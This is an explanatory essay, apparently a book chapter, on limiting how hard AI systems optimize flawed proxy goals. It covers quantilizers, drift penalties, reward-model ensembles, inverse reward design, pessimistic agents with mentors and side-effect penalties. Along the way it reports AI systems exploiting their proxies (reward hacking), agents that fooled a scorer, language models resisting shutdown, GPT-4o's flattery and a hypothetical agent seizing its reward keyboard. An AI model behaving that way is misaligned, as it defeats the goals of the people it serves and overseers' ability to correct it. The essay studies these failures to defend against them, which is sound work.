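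The systems that fully optimized the three proxies exploited all of them. The car stayed on a hill to the right, the robot leaned over and fell, and the pinball player trapped the ball. Carey built the quantilizers by training neural networks to imitate only the recordings of people doing each task that had the highest proxy scores.

The quantilizers did better than the optimizers on the true goal in every task. With the hopping robot, imitating the top 1 percent of recordings also worked substantially better than imitating all of them, but larger fractions brought little benefit. In the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization outperformed the baselines, which overstates these results.

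In theory, pinball should have been the easiest case because it was the only task where the proxy never underrated anything. The disappointing result may be due to a lack of data. Carey had 380 recorded games, so the top 1 percent contained only about four, too few for a network to learn much from. The theorem assumes the system can sample from the exact base distribution, but a real system has to learn an approximation from examples.

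### Why a drift penalty protects less

A drift penalty, the more common safeguard for language models, also keeps a system near a base distribution, but it gives a weaker guarantee against rare disasters.

For each action, consider the multiplier, which is the action's new probability divided by its base probability. A quantilizer limits the largest multiplier. Drift is the average of the multiplier's logarithm, and logarithms grow slowly, so a system can make a very rare action vastly more likely without drifting far. Chi-squared divergence, another measure of change, depends on the average of the multiplier itself. Suppose a disaster has a base probability of one in a million, and each limit is just loose enough to permit a 1 percent quantilizer:

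| Quantity limited | Limit | Highest possible chance of the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Largest multiplier | 100 | 0.01% |
| Average multiplier (chi-squared) | 100 | 1% |
| Average logarithm of the multiplier (drift) | log 100, or about 4.6 | 38% |

A drift penalty does better if the proxy score has an upper and a lower limit. The multiplier is then at most e^(range ÷ β), where the range is the difference between the two limits and β is the weight of the penalty. For scores between 0 and 1 and a β of 0.25, this is about 55. If the proxy can overrate an action without limit, the multiplier has no limit either, which is why heavy-tailed errors can make a drift penalty fail. Carey similarly argues that methods that add an imitation score to a proxy score can have arbitrarily severe losses if the proxy's errors have no limit.

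Best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and a program picks the one with the highest score, limits the chance of harm in the same way as a quantilizer. The program can pick a harmful answer only if the model writes one, which is at most n times as likely with n answers as with a single answer. Picking the best of 100 answers therefore multiplies the chance of a harmful answer by at most 100, the same limit as for a 1 percent quantilizer. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 averages 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, slightly less than the quantilizer's 2.7. Developers could approximate the quantilizer by having a model write 1,000 answers and picking one of the top ten at random.

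Experiments on language models have tested relatives of the quantilizer. Laidlaw and colleagues found that, in their four settings, including the language model, a chi-squared penalty was better than the usual drift penalty at preventing the system from exploiting its proxy. Their penalty measures change in the situations a system ends up in as well as in its individual actions. Huang and colleagues (2025) designed a way of selecting answers that relies less on the reward model where its ratings are uncertain. They proved that, unlike best-of-n sampling, it doesn't get worse as the number of candidate answers grows, and found benefits across several tasks and models. These results support the idea of limiting the multiplier, but the tests measured average quality, which is weak evidence about one-in-a-million disasters.

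### Stopping when things get worse

Developers can also limit optimization by stopping it early. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this had about the same effect as a drift penalty. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* gives a stopping rule that provably avoids the fall in true reward, but developers can use it only if they know how far apart the proxy and the true reward might be.

Neth suggests a version, which he calls *chill optimization*, for people who have no such knowledge. They build the best proxy they can and let the system optimize it. If the world starts getting worse, they stop, look for a better proxy and begin again. They only have to notice whether things are getting better or worse overall, whereas Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's plan for revising the proxy would require them to measure everything they value and say how much each part matters.

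This approach may never reach the best achievable outcome, and it may not even improve on the present, since true value could fall from the first step. But people who notice the fall and stop will avoid the long decline that comes from pushing the same proxy further. OpenAI did roughly this when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o.

Neth thinks noticing the fall is the hard part. The damage may appear only after a delay. If a university department's pursuit of publications harms its research by one unit a year, but the harm takes five years to show, the department loses about five units before anyone sees a reason to stop. The cause can also be unclear. A natural disaster or a hostile competitor may make things worse while the system is doing good, or other improvements may hide harm the system is doing.

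An AI system must also let people stop it. Neth mentions some evidence that current language models resist being shut down, though he thinks it is unclear how much of this is role-play. He still considers getting AI systems to accept shutdown easier than designing an ideal proxy for every situation. That seems right for systems whose mistakes people can undo. A quantilizer's guarantee applies before anyone sees any damage, so it is more useful against mistakes that people can't undo.

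### Goldilocks' Law

All these methods assume that optimizing an imperfect goal to a limited degree does some good. Marklund and colleagues prove a version of this claim, which they call *Goldilocks' Law*. In their model, even a proxy with almost no information about what people want can improve on the contemporary value (roughly what people have before they use any AI), as long as the agent optimizes the proxy weakly enough.

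The agent starts with an equal mixture of the best uninformed policies, and a penalty on drift keeps it near that mixture. A setting called λ determines how hard it optimizes. When λ is zero, the agent leaves the mixture unchanged. As λ rises, it shifts probability towards policies with higher proxy scores, as the Boltzmann optimizer does. The theorem requires the numbers of possible policies and outcomes to be finite. It also requires some chance that some of the starting policies are better than others in the real environment, because otherwise shifting probability among them would achieve nothing.

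To prove the theorem, Marklund and colleagues construct a proxy by scaling down the true goal and adding a lot of random noise. The noise is as likely to favour a bad policy as a good one, so its effects cancel out on average when the proxy is optimised very weakly. The scaled-down true goal always favours better policies, so weak enough optimisation is an improvement on average.

Suppose an agent can choose among a million policies. Almost all of them lead to one of two ordinary outcomes, worth 1 and 0.8, but 1,000 of them each lead to a different strange outcome worth nothing. The proxy used to score the outcomes is almost pure noise. Weak optimization of the proxy slightly favours policies that lead to the better ordinary outcome, and the strange outcomes hardly matter because so few policies lead to them. A maximizer picks the outcome with the highest score, however few policies lead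 to it. Only two of the 1,002 outcomes are ordinary, so it chooses a strange one more than 99 percent of the time.

The theorem supports the optimistic view by showing that a goal can be useful without being nearly correct. But it proves only that a suitable proxy exists for any amount of information, so it doesn't apply to every poor proxy. If a proxy is wrong in a consistent direction, for example because its sign is reversed, even weak optimization can do harm. The theorem also doesn't identify the right λ or guarantee more than a tiny improvement. Marklund and colleagues call reducing the risk without giving up capability an important open problem.

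### When ordinary behaviour isn't safe

The bound on a quantilizer's harm depends on how safe the base distribution is. If ordinary actions cause a disaster once in 1,000 decisions instead of once in a million, a 1 percent quantilizer could cause one in every 10 decisions. People might reduce the base rate by modeling the base distribution on careful experts and excluding actions they know to be dangerous. But an AI system may face situations in which no human has a safe record, such as controlling thousands of computers at once.

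A system usually can't consult the trusted expert directly, so it relies on a model that predicts what the expert would do. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024), Cohen, Hutter and colleagues argue that relying on a predictor can defeat a drift penalty. In a new situation, a good predictor gives some probability to actions the expert would never take. An advanced system could bring about such a situation and then take one of those actions without drifting far from the predictor. If the predictor gives a 1 in 1,000 chance to a simple but harmful way of behaving, switching to it adds only about 6.9 nats of drift, and continuing may add little more once the predictor gives that behavior a high probability.

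Cohen and colleagues support the argument with theorems and an experiment in which they trained a language model by reinforcement learning. They say current systems are too weak to show exactly the failure they predict, but that the experiment makes it plausible the theory matters in practice. A quantilizer has the same weakness, because its bound applies to the predictor's expected harm rather than the expert's. With a q of 1 percent, a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm under the predictor could become 1 in 10. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a system should instead avoid anything the expert *might* not do, which would make it more cautious in unfamiliar situations.

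### Harmful combinations of ordinary actions

A series of ordinary actions can add up to something that no ordinary person would do. For example, engineers type each of the commands in a typical cyberattack every day, but rarely in that order. How well quantilizing protects against such plans therefore depends on whether the system quantilizes each step or the whole plan.

Suppose a harmful plan has ten steps, and the chance that a human would carry out all of them is one in a trillion. A system that keeps the top 10 percent of actions at each step could make every step ten times as likely. The whole plan would then be ten billion times as likely, raising its chance to one in 100. If the system instead ranked complete ten-step plans and kept the top 10 percent, the chance could rise to at most one in 100 billion.

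A quantilizer scores much lower when it ranks whole plans than when it ranks the actions at each step. If the scores for each step are independent and follow bell curves, choosing from the top 10 percent at each step adds an average of 1.8 standard deviations per step. Choosing from the top 10 percent of whole plans adds only about 0.55 per step for ten-step plans and less than 0.2 for 100-step plans.

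Quantilizing each step is safe if the harm from each step doesn't depend on the other steps and the harms add up. The total harm is then at most ten times what the human would cause, however many steps there are. This assumption is reasonable for a system that answers unrelated questions from different people, but not for an agent that works on one project for days. MIRI lists repeated decisions among the cases that ordinary quantilizers handle badly. LessWrong's *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, and the problem with repeated decisions is one good reason to agree.

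### Usefulness and competition

People want advanced AI partly because it might do things they can't do themselves. Suppose one in a trillion of the research plans a human might write would cure a certain cancer. Even if the proxy ranked that plan first, a 1 percent quantilizer would choose it only once in ten billion tries. An even chance would require a q so small that the bound would let harm rise by a factor of 500 billion. A quantilizer is therefore best suited to tasks that people can already do fairly well.

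Taylor offers a partial remedy, which she calls targeted impact. According to MIRI, builders would require the quantilizer to have a low impact only in a specified domain, not everywhere. It could then gain much of the benefit of maximizing while keeping the risks down. But whoever decides which parts of the world need protection may leave one out, as can happen when specifying any other goal.

A system that aims for good results rather than the best ones might still build a maximizer to achieve them. MIRI answers that a quantilizer won't do this if building a maximizer would be bizarre under the base distribution. This was more reassuring in 2015, because people now routinely hand tasks to capable AI agents. If the base distribution imitates a modern programmer, launching such an agent is an ordinary action, so builders would have to exclude it deliberately.

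Even a quantilizer that works perfectly doesn't restrain anyone else's system. Suppose ten companies each make 1,000 decisions, and nine of them keep the chance of disaster to at most one in 10,000 per decision. Together those nine would cause at most 0.9 disasters on average. If the tenth company's maximizer causes a disaster in one decision out of 100, it would cause ten on average. That company might also win customers from the others, because its system gets better results until something goes wrong. If Grace is right that the market will favour optimizers stronger than is good for society, companies probably won't adopt strict limits without some outside pressure.

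## The lava experiment and planning for several possible goals

A quantilizer chooses at random among good actions, but it still ranks them by a single goal that may be wrong. Builders can instead give a system several possible goals and have it avoid any plan that scores terribly on any of them. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) tested this idea on a simulated robot whose designer had not accounted for lava.

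### The written reward as evidence

The designer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She expects the robot to encounter only grass, dirt and targets, so she writes a reward that covers those three and works well on maps that contain nothing else. If the robot then encounters lava and follows her reward literally, it has no reason to avoid the lava and may drive straight through.

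Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot treat the reward as evidence about what Alice wants. They assume that she probably wrote a reward that produces good behaviour, by her true goal, on the maps she had in mind:

chance of writing a reward ∝ e^(β × true value of the behaviour it produces on those maps)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β represents how good Alice is at designing rewards. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the reward she wrote to the goals that would explain it.

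Suppose Alice can write only two rewards, one that sends the robot along a dirt path and one that sends it across the grass. Her preferred route is worth 10 to her and the other is worth 8. The robot starts out considering both preferences equally likely. If β is 1, a designer who dislikes grass writes the first reward 88 percent of the time, and a designer who likes grass writes it 12 percent of the time. When Alice writes the first reward, the robot becomes 88 percent confident that she dislikes grass. If β is 2, it becomes 98 percent confident.

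Alice's maps had no lava on them, so a designer who dreads lava and one who doesn't mind it would be equally likely to write her reward. The robot therefore learns nothing about lava from her reward. It becomes confident about the terrain she considered and stays unsure about everything else.

The robot samples possible goals from its beliefs and looks for the route with the best worst-case score across them. Some of those goals heavily penalize lava, so the robot goes around it.

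### What happened in the simulation

The robot moved around a grid. The training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and lava covered 5 percent of the test map. The researchers measured how often the robot entered lava and compared it with a robot that took the reward literally. They tried four versions:

- **A new terrain type.** The robot could recognize lava as a separate kind of terrain, but the training map had none.
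- **Two sensors.** Both sensors identified the training terrain correctly, but lava looked like grass to one and like a target to the other.
- **Raw observations.** The robot had no lava detector and saw only 50 numbers for each square. The researchers derived the reward from 1,000 examples of familiar terrain.
- **A classifier.** A program first sorted each square into one of the three familiar types, and the reward depended on its verdict.

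The cautious robot did substantially better than the literal one, and it avoided the problem reliably in the first two versions. In the second, it went to a target that both sensors recognized. The classifier version was much harder for both robots. The literal robot did worse because the program was fairly likely to mistake at least one square of lava for a target. The cautious robot considered only goals that were weighted sums of the raw numbers, and the program's classifications didn't fit that form, so it had to find a goal that roughly matched the reward and also work out how uncertain to be about it.

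The third version is the most impressive because the robot avoided a danger that its designer had forgotten and that the robot had no category for. But the world was tiny, and the researchers chose the flawed rewards themselves. Real designers may make more systematic mistakes than the formula assumes, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues planned to study those mistakes later.

### Why uncertainty alone is not caution

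A system can be unsure of its goal and still take a terrible risk. Suppose it is choosing between two plans and considers three goals possible:

| Plan | Goal 1 (98% likely) | Goal 2 (1%) | Goal 3 (1%) | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | −100 | 8.9 | −100 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 5 | about 6 | 5 |

A system that maximizes the average chooses A, while one that plans for the worst case chooses B. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning for the average is the same as having one fixed goal, the weighted average of the candidates. The system's uncertainty then makes no difference to its choice.

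If the numbers are right, choosing A may be reasonable, because a better result the rest of the time may justify a 1 percent chance of disaster. But B would have the higher average if the third goal were more than about 3.7 percent likely, or if A scored below about −391 on it. People can rarely estimate such unlikely and extreme possibilities that precisely, which is a good reason not to rely on the average.

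A system can also plan for something between the average and the worst case. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which an agent can take a shortcut across a square whose reward it doesn't know. On average, crossing scores 8.0 and going around 5.2, so an agent that uses the average crosses. If the agent instead subtracts two standard deviations, a measure of its uncertainty, crossing scores 2.7 and the agent goes around. Subtracting one would leave about 5.35, so it would still cross. The agent's caution therefore depends on how many standard deviations someone chooses to subtract.

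Uncertainty does give an averaging system a reason to ask questions. If it could learn which of the three goals was correct before choosing a plan, it would score 9.95 on average instead of 8.9, so it should ask whenever getting a reliable answer lowers its score by less than 1.05. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that asks the designer to compare possible rewards, choosing the most informative questions. This system did substantially better in test environments than the original method.

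### What planning for the worst case guarantees

If the true goal is one of the candidates, the chosen plan's true value is at least its lowest score. The system chose the plan whose lowest score is highest, so if doing nothing was an option and scores 0 under every candidate, the chosen plan is worth at least 0 by the true goal.

This guarantee holds however strongly the system optimizes. It limits how much worse off people can be than if the system had done nothing, but it doesn't limit how far they can fall short of the best possible outcome. In the table, people fall 4 points short of a possible 10 if the first goal is correct. If the system does nothing, they get none of the benefit.

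The guarantee depends on what counts as zero. Suppose the system scores each plan by how much better it is than plan A. Plan A then scores 0 under all three goals, and B scores −4, −4 and 105. The lowest scores are 0 for A and −4 for B, so the system chooses A, even though the difference between the two plans under each goal is the same as before.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed this problem and tried several zero points. If the robot's starting position counts as zero, a very unsure robot tends to stay there. They got the best results by using the robot's typical experience on the training map as zero, probably because the test map was similar. Staying put is a sensible zero point for a robot near lava, but not for a car on a motorway.

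### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, proved what a similar kind of caution could achieve in an idealized agent. The agent considers a set of world-models, each of which predicts what it will observe and what reward it will get. It keeps the most probable models, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, such as 95 percent. It then picks the plan with the highest worst-case reward across those models.

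Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it also has a mentor, who might be a human. At each step, the agent randomly draws a world-model and a model of the mentor from its beliefs and uses them to estimate how much reward the mentor would get. If that estimate exceeds the agent's pessimistic estimate of its own reward by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the next action. The mentor also chooses when every plan might get no reward.

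Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor, and that the chance that it asks for help falls towards zero. Their main safety result is that if an event has never happened and the agent's models can detect it, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the first to cause it, even if nobody described the event or marked it as bad.

The proof uses a world-model that matches the real world until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Nothing the agent observes beforehand can be evidence against this model. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep the model, the worst-case value of causing the event is zero, so the agent does something else or lets the mentor choose.

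The chance that the agent breaks this rule is at most

(1 − s) ÷ (w × c)

Here s is the share of belief the agent covers, w is the probability it initially gives the true world-model, and c is how likely the model with the zero rewards is compared with the true one. Suppose w and c are both 1 in 1,000. To keep the chance below 1 percent, the agent would have to cover 99.999999 percent of its belief. If it first watched the mentor long enough to raise w to one half, it would still have to cover 99.9995 percent.

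An agent that pessimistic might never do anything useful. In a post also called *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen writes that a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts to act, and that he doesn't know how useful the agent would be. The theorem also covers only the first occurrence of an event. If an oil spill has already happened, the theorem doesn't rule out the agent causing another of the same kind.

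The design might discourage an agent from tampering with its own reward. Suppose people type the agent's reward on a keyboard according to how satisfied they are. Everything the agent has seen fits two models, one in which the reward is whatever someone types and another in which it is people's satisfaction. Seizing the keyboard is excellent under the first model and bad under the second, so a pessimistic agent that considers both leaves the keyboard alone. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, by contrast, worked hard to fool a scorer. Cohen and Hutter present the keyboard argument as informal, and they have no practical algorithm for a powerful agent of this kind.

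### Groups of reward models

For language models, developers can get a rough version of the same caution by training several reward models and using the lowest score. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same comparisons, each with a different random starting point and order of examples. As in Gao and colleagues' experiment, a much larger reward model judged the comparisons in place of people. In some runs the researchers reversed a quarter of its judgments to imitate human disagreement.

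When a program picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, using the lowest of the five scores prevented any fall in true quality. Final quality was up to about 30 percent higher than with a single reward model, and up to about 75 percent higher with the reversed verdicts. Averaging the five scores also raised quality, but with the reversed verdicts, quality still fell later.

Under reinforcement learning, using the lowest score reduced the fall but did not eliminate it. Adding a small drift penalty stopped the fall without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, the researchers needed a penalty 20 times as large to stop the fall, and this made the trained model considerably worse.

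*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used real human comparisons for two of its three tasks and got more mixed results. For each task and model size, the researchers trained 25 reward models from five language models that they had pretrained separately. The 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary answers, but their scores differed much more on answers that a system had optimized to score highly on one of them.

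Groups of reward models worked best when their members came from different pretrained models. In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, the summaries that such a group selected beat the original model's 90 percent of the time, compared with 87.3 percent for groups that shared a pretrained model and 85.3 percent for single reward models. Both kinds of group averaged their members' scores. Taking the lowest score was generally worse than other ways of combining scores, which conflicts with the case for planning for the worst.

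Even in the best groups, the reward models shared some mistakes, so the lowest score was also high for answers that exploited them. Lists made up about 8 percent of the answers in a chat assistant's training comparisons, but about half of the assistant's answers after reinforcement learning against a group of five reward models. Reddit summaries doubled in length, and when a group rewarded summaries for factual accuracy, the summaries left out numbers.

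Suppose each of five reward models overrates 10 percent of bad answers. If their errors are independent, all five overrate only 1 in 100,000 bad answers. But if half of each model's errors are common to all of them, all five overrate at least 5 percent. Adding more models that share these errors can't bring that below 5 percent, and a strong optimizer will select for those answers.

Researchers were still working on this weakness in 2025 and 2026. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) also concludes from earlier studies that different seeds or models don't guarantee different errors once a system optimizes against them. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) replaces the group with one reward model, which is trained to lower the scores of answers that a language model picks for their high scores, while still predicting people's choices. *Provably avoiding over-optimization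 in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses the lowest of several estimates in a method that trains a language model directly on people's choices.

These methods should help when reward models are unreliable on unfamiliar answers, but they can't be expected to correct a mistake in the human choices used for training. If raters consistently prefer flattery, every reward model trained on their choices can learn to reward it. Users' ratings of GPT-4o, for example, rewarded flattery.

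### Penalties for side effects

Builders can also discourage a system from changing things that its task doesn't require it to change. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested a method called attainable utility preservation. It gives the agent some extra goals, which can be random, and subtracts a penalty whenever an action changes how well the agent could pursue them:

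training reward = task reward − λ × average change in ability, compared with doing nothing

The agent uses the extra goals as rough stand-ins for the true goal rather than pursuing them. This assumes that an action that greatly affects many goals probably affects the true one too.

In the example of the robot that knocked over a vase while carrying boxes, suppose going around the vase reduces the task reward by 2 points, and breaking it changes the robot's ability to pursue the extra goals by 10 points on average. If λ is 0.1, the penalty for breaking the vase is 1, so the robot breaks it, but if λ is 0.5, the penalty is 5 and the robot goes around. The method also penalizes gains in ability, so it discourages an agent from collecting passwords it doesn't need.

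Turner and colleagues tested the method in SafeLife, a game in which an agent builds or removes patterns of living cells. The game also contains fragile green patterns that the task reward ignores. The researchers used only one extra goal, which a neural network had generated from random exploration. The results, compared with the same learning method without a penalty, were as follows:

| Task | Damage to green patterns | Task reward |
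|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, simple maps | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

The penalty reduced the damage in every task, by between a quarter and nearly three quarters. It is surprising that one arbitrary goal protected the green patterns at all. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns makes most goals harder to achieve, so nearly any goal can reveal the damage.

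They also tested a simpler penalty on every difference from the starting map. With this penalty, the agent sometimes did less damage on maps that didn't change on their own, but when new cells kept appearing, it wandered around and usually earned nothing. Such a penalty is also the same whether the agent just moves a box or wedges it permanently in a corner.

If λ is fixed, a large enough task reward can still outweigh the penalty for side effects. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes adjusting λ while the system is running, with formal guarantees about how often the system breaks its limits. A deeper problem, which *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out, is that the penalty protects the agent's own options. An action could badly hurt a person while leaving the agent just as able to pursue its extra goals.

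### Too few candidates or too many

All the candidate goals may be wrong in the same way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that sees each square as amounts of red, green and blue and considers only goals that are weighted sums of these. None of those goals is likely to come close to what Alice wants. Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world-model is among those their agent considers. If every candidate omits something people value, planning for the worst case doesn't protect it, and a strong optimizer may sacrifice it, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem predicts.

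People can reduce this risk by adding candidates, but each new candidate could also lead the system to reject a plan, even a good one. Suppose each candidate has an independent 1 percent chance of rating a good plan as terrible. The chance that none of them does is 90 percent with 10 candidates, 37 percent with 100, and 0.004 percent with 1,000. A system with a very broad set of candidates would therefore reject almost every plan.

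Researchers discuss paralysis in their work on all these methods except groups of reward models. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as carefully as it avoids lava. When Turner and colleagues raised λ far enough, their agent stopped moving altogether. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 experiment by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

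Asking people is the most promising approach, because their answers can rule out mistaken candidate goals without making the system act on a guess. It works only if people can judge the options. Marklund and colleagues assume that people are unsure of their preferences only because they have almost no time, and that they could describe them correctly if they had enough. If that is right, more questions should bring the system closer to the true goal. But some questions, such as whether a world of blissful minds without friendships would be good, may stay hard however long people think about them.

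Planning for several possible goals can therefore turn an extreme loss into a moderate one if at least one of those goals counts the disaster as bad, the system correctly predicts that its plan would cause the disaster, and a safe alternative exists. For a power company's coding agent, the safe alternative could often be to leave a decision to the engineers. The company would lose some of the benefit of using the agent but would avoid the blackout.

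A quantilizer doesn't need a candidate goal that gives the disaster a low score, but it does need ordinary actions to be safe. Builders could combine the two methods by ranking ordinary actions by their lowest score across the candidate goals instead of by a single proxy. The experiments offer only indirect evidence about catastrophes, because their worst outcomes were a simulated robot in lava, damaged patterns in a game and poor answers from a language model.
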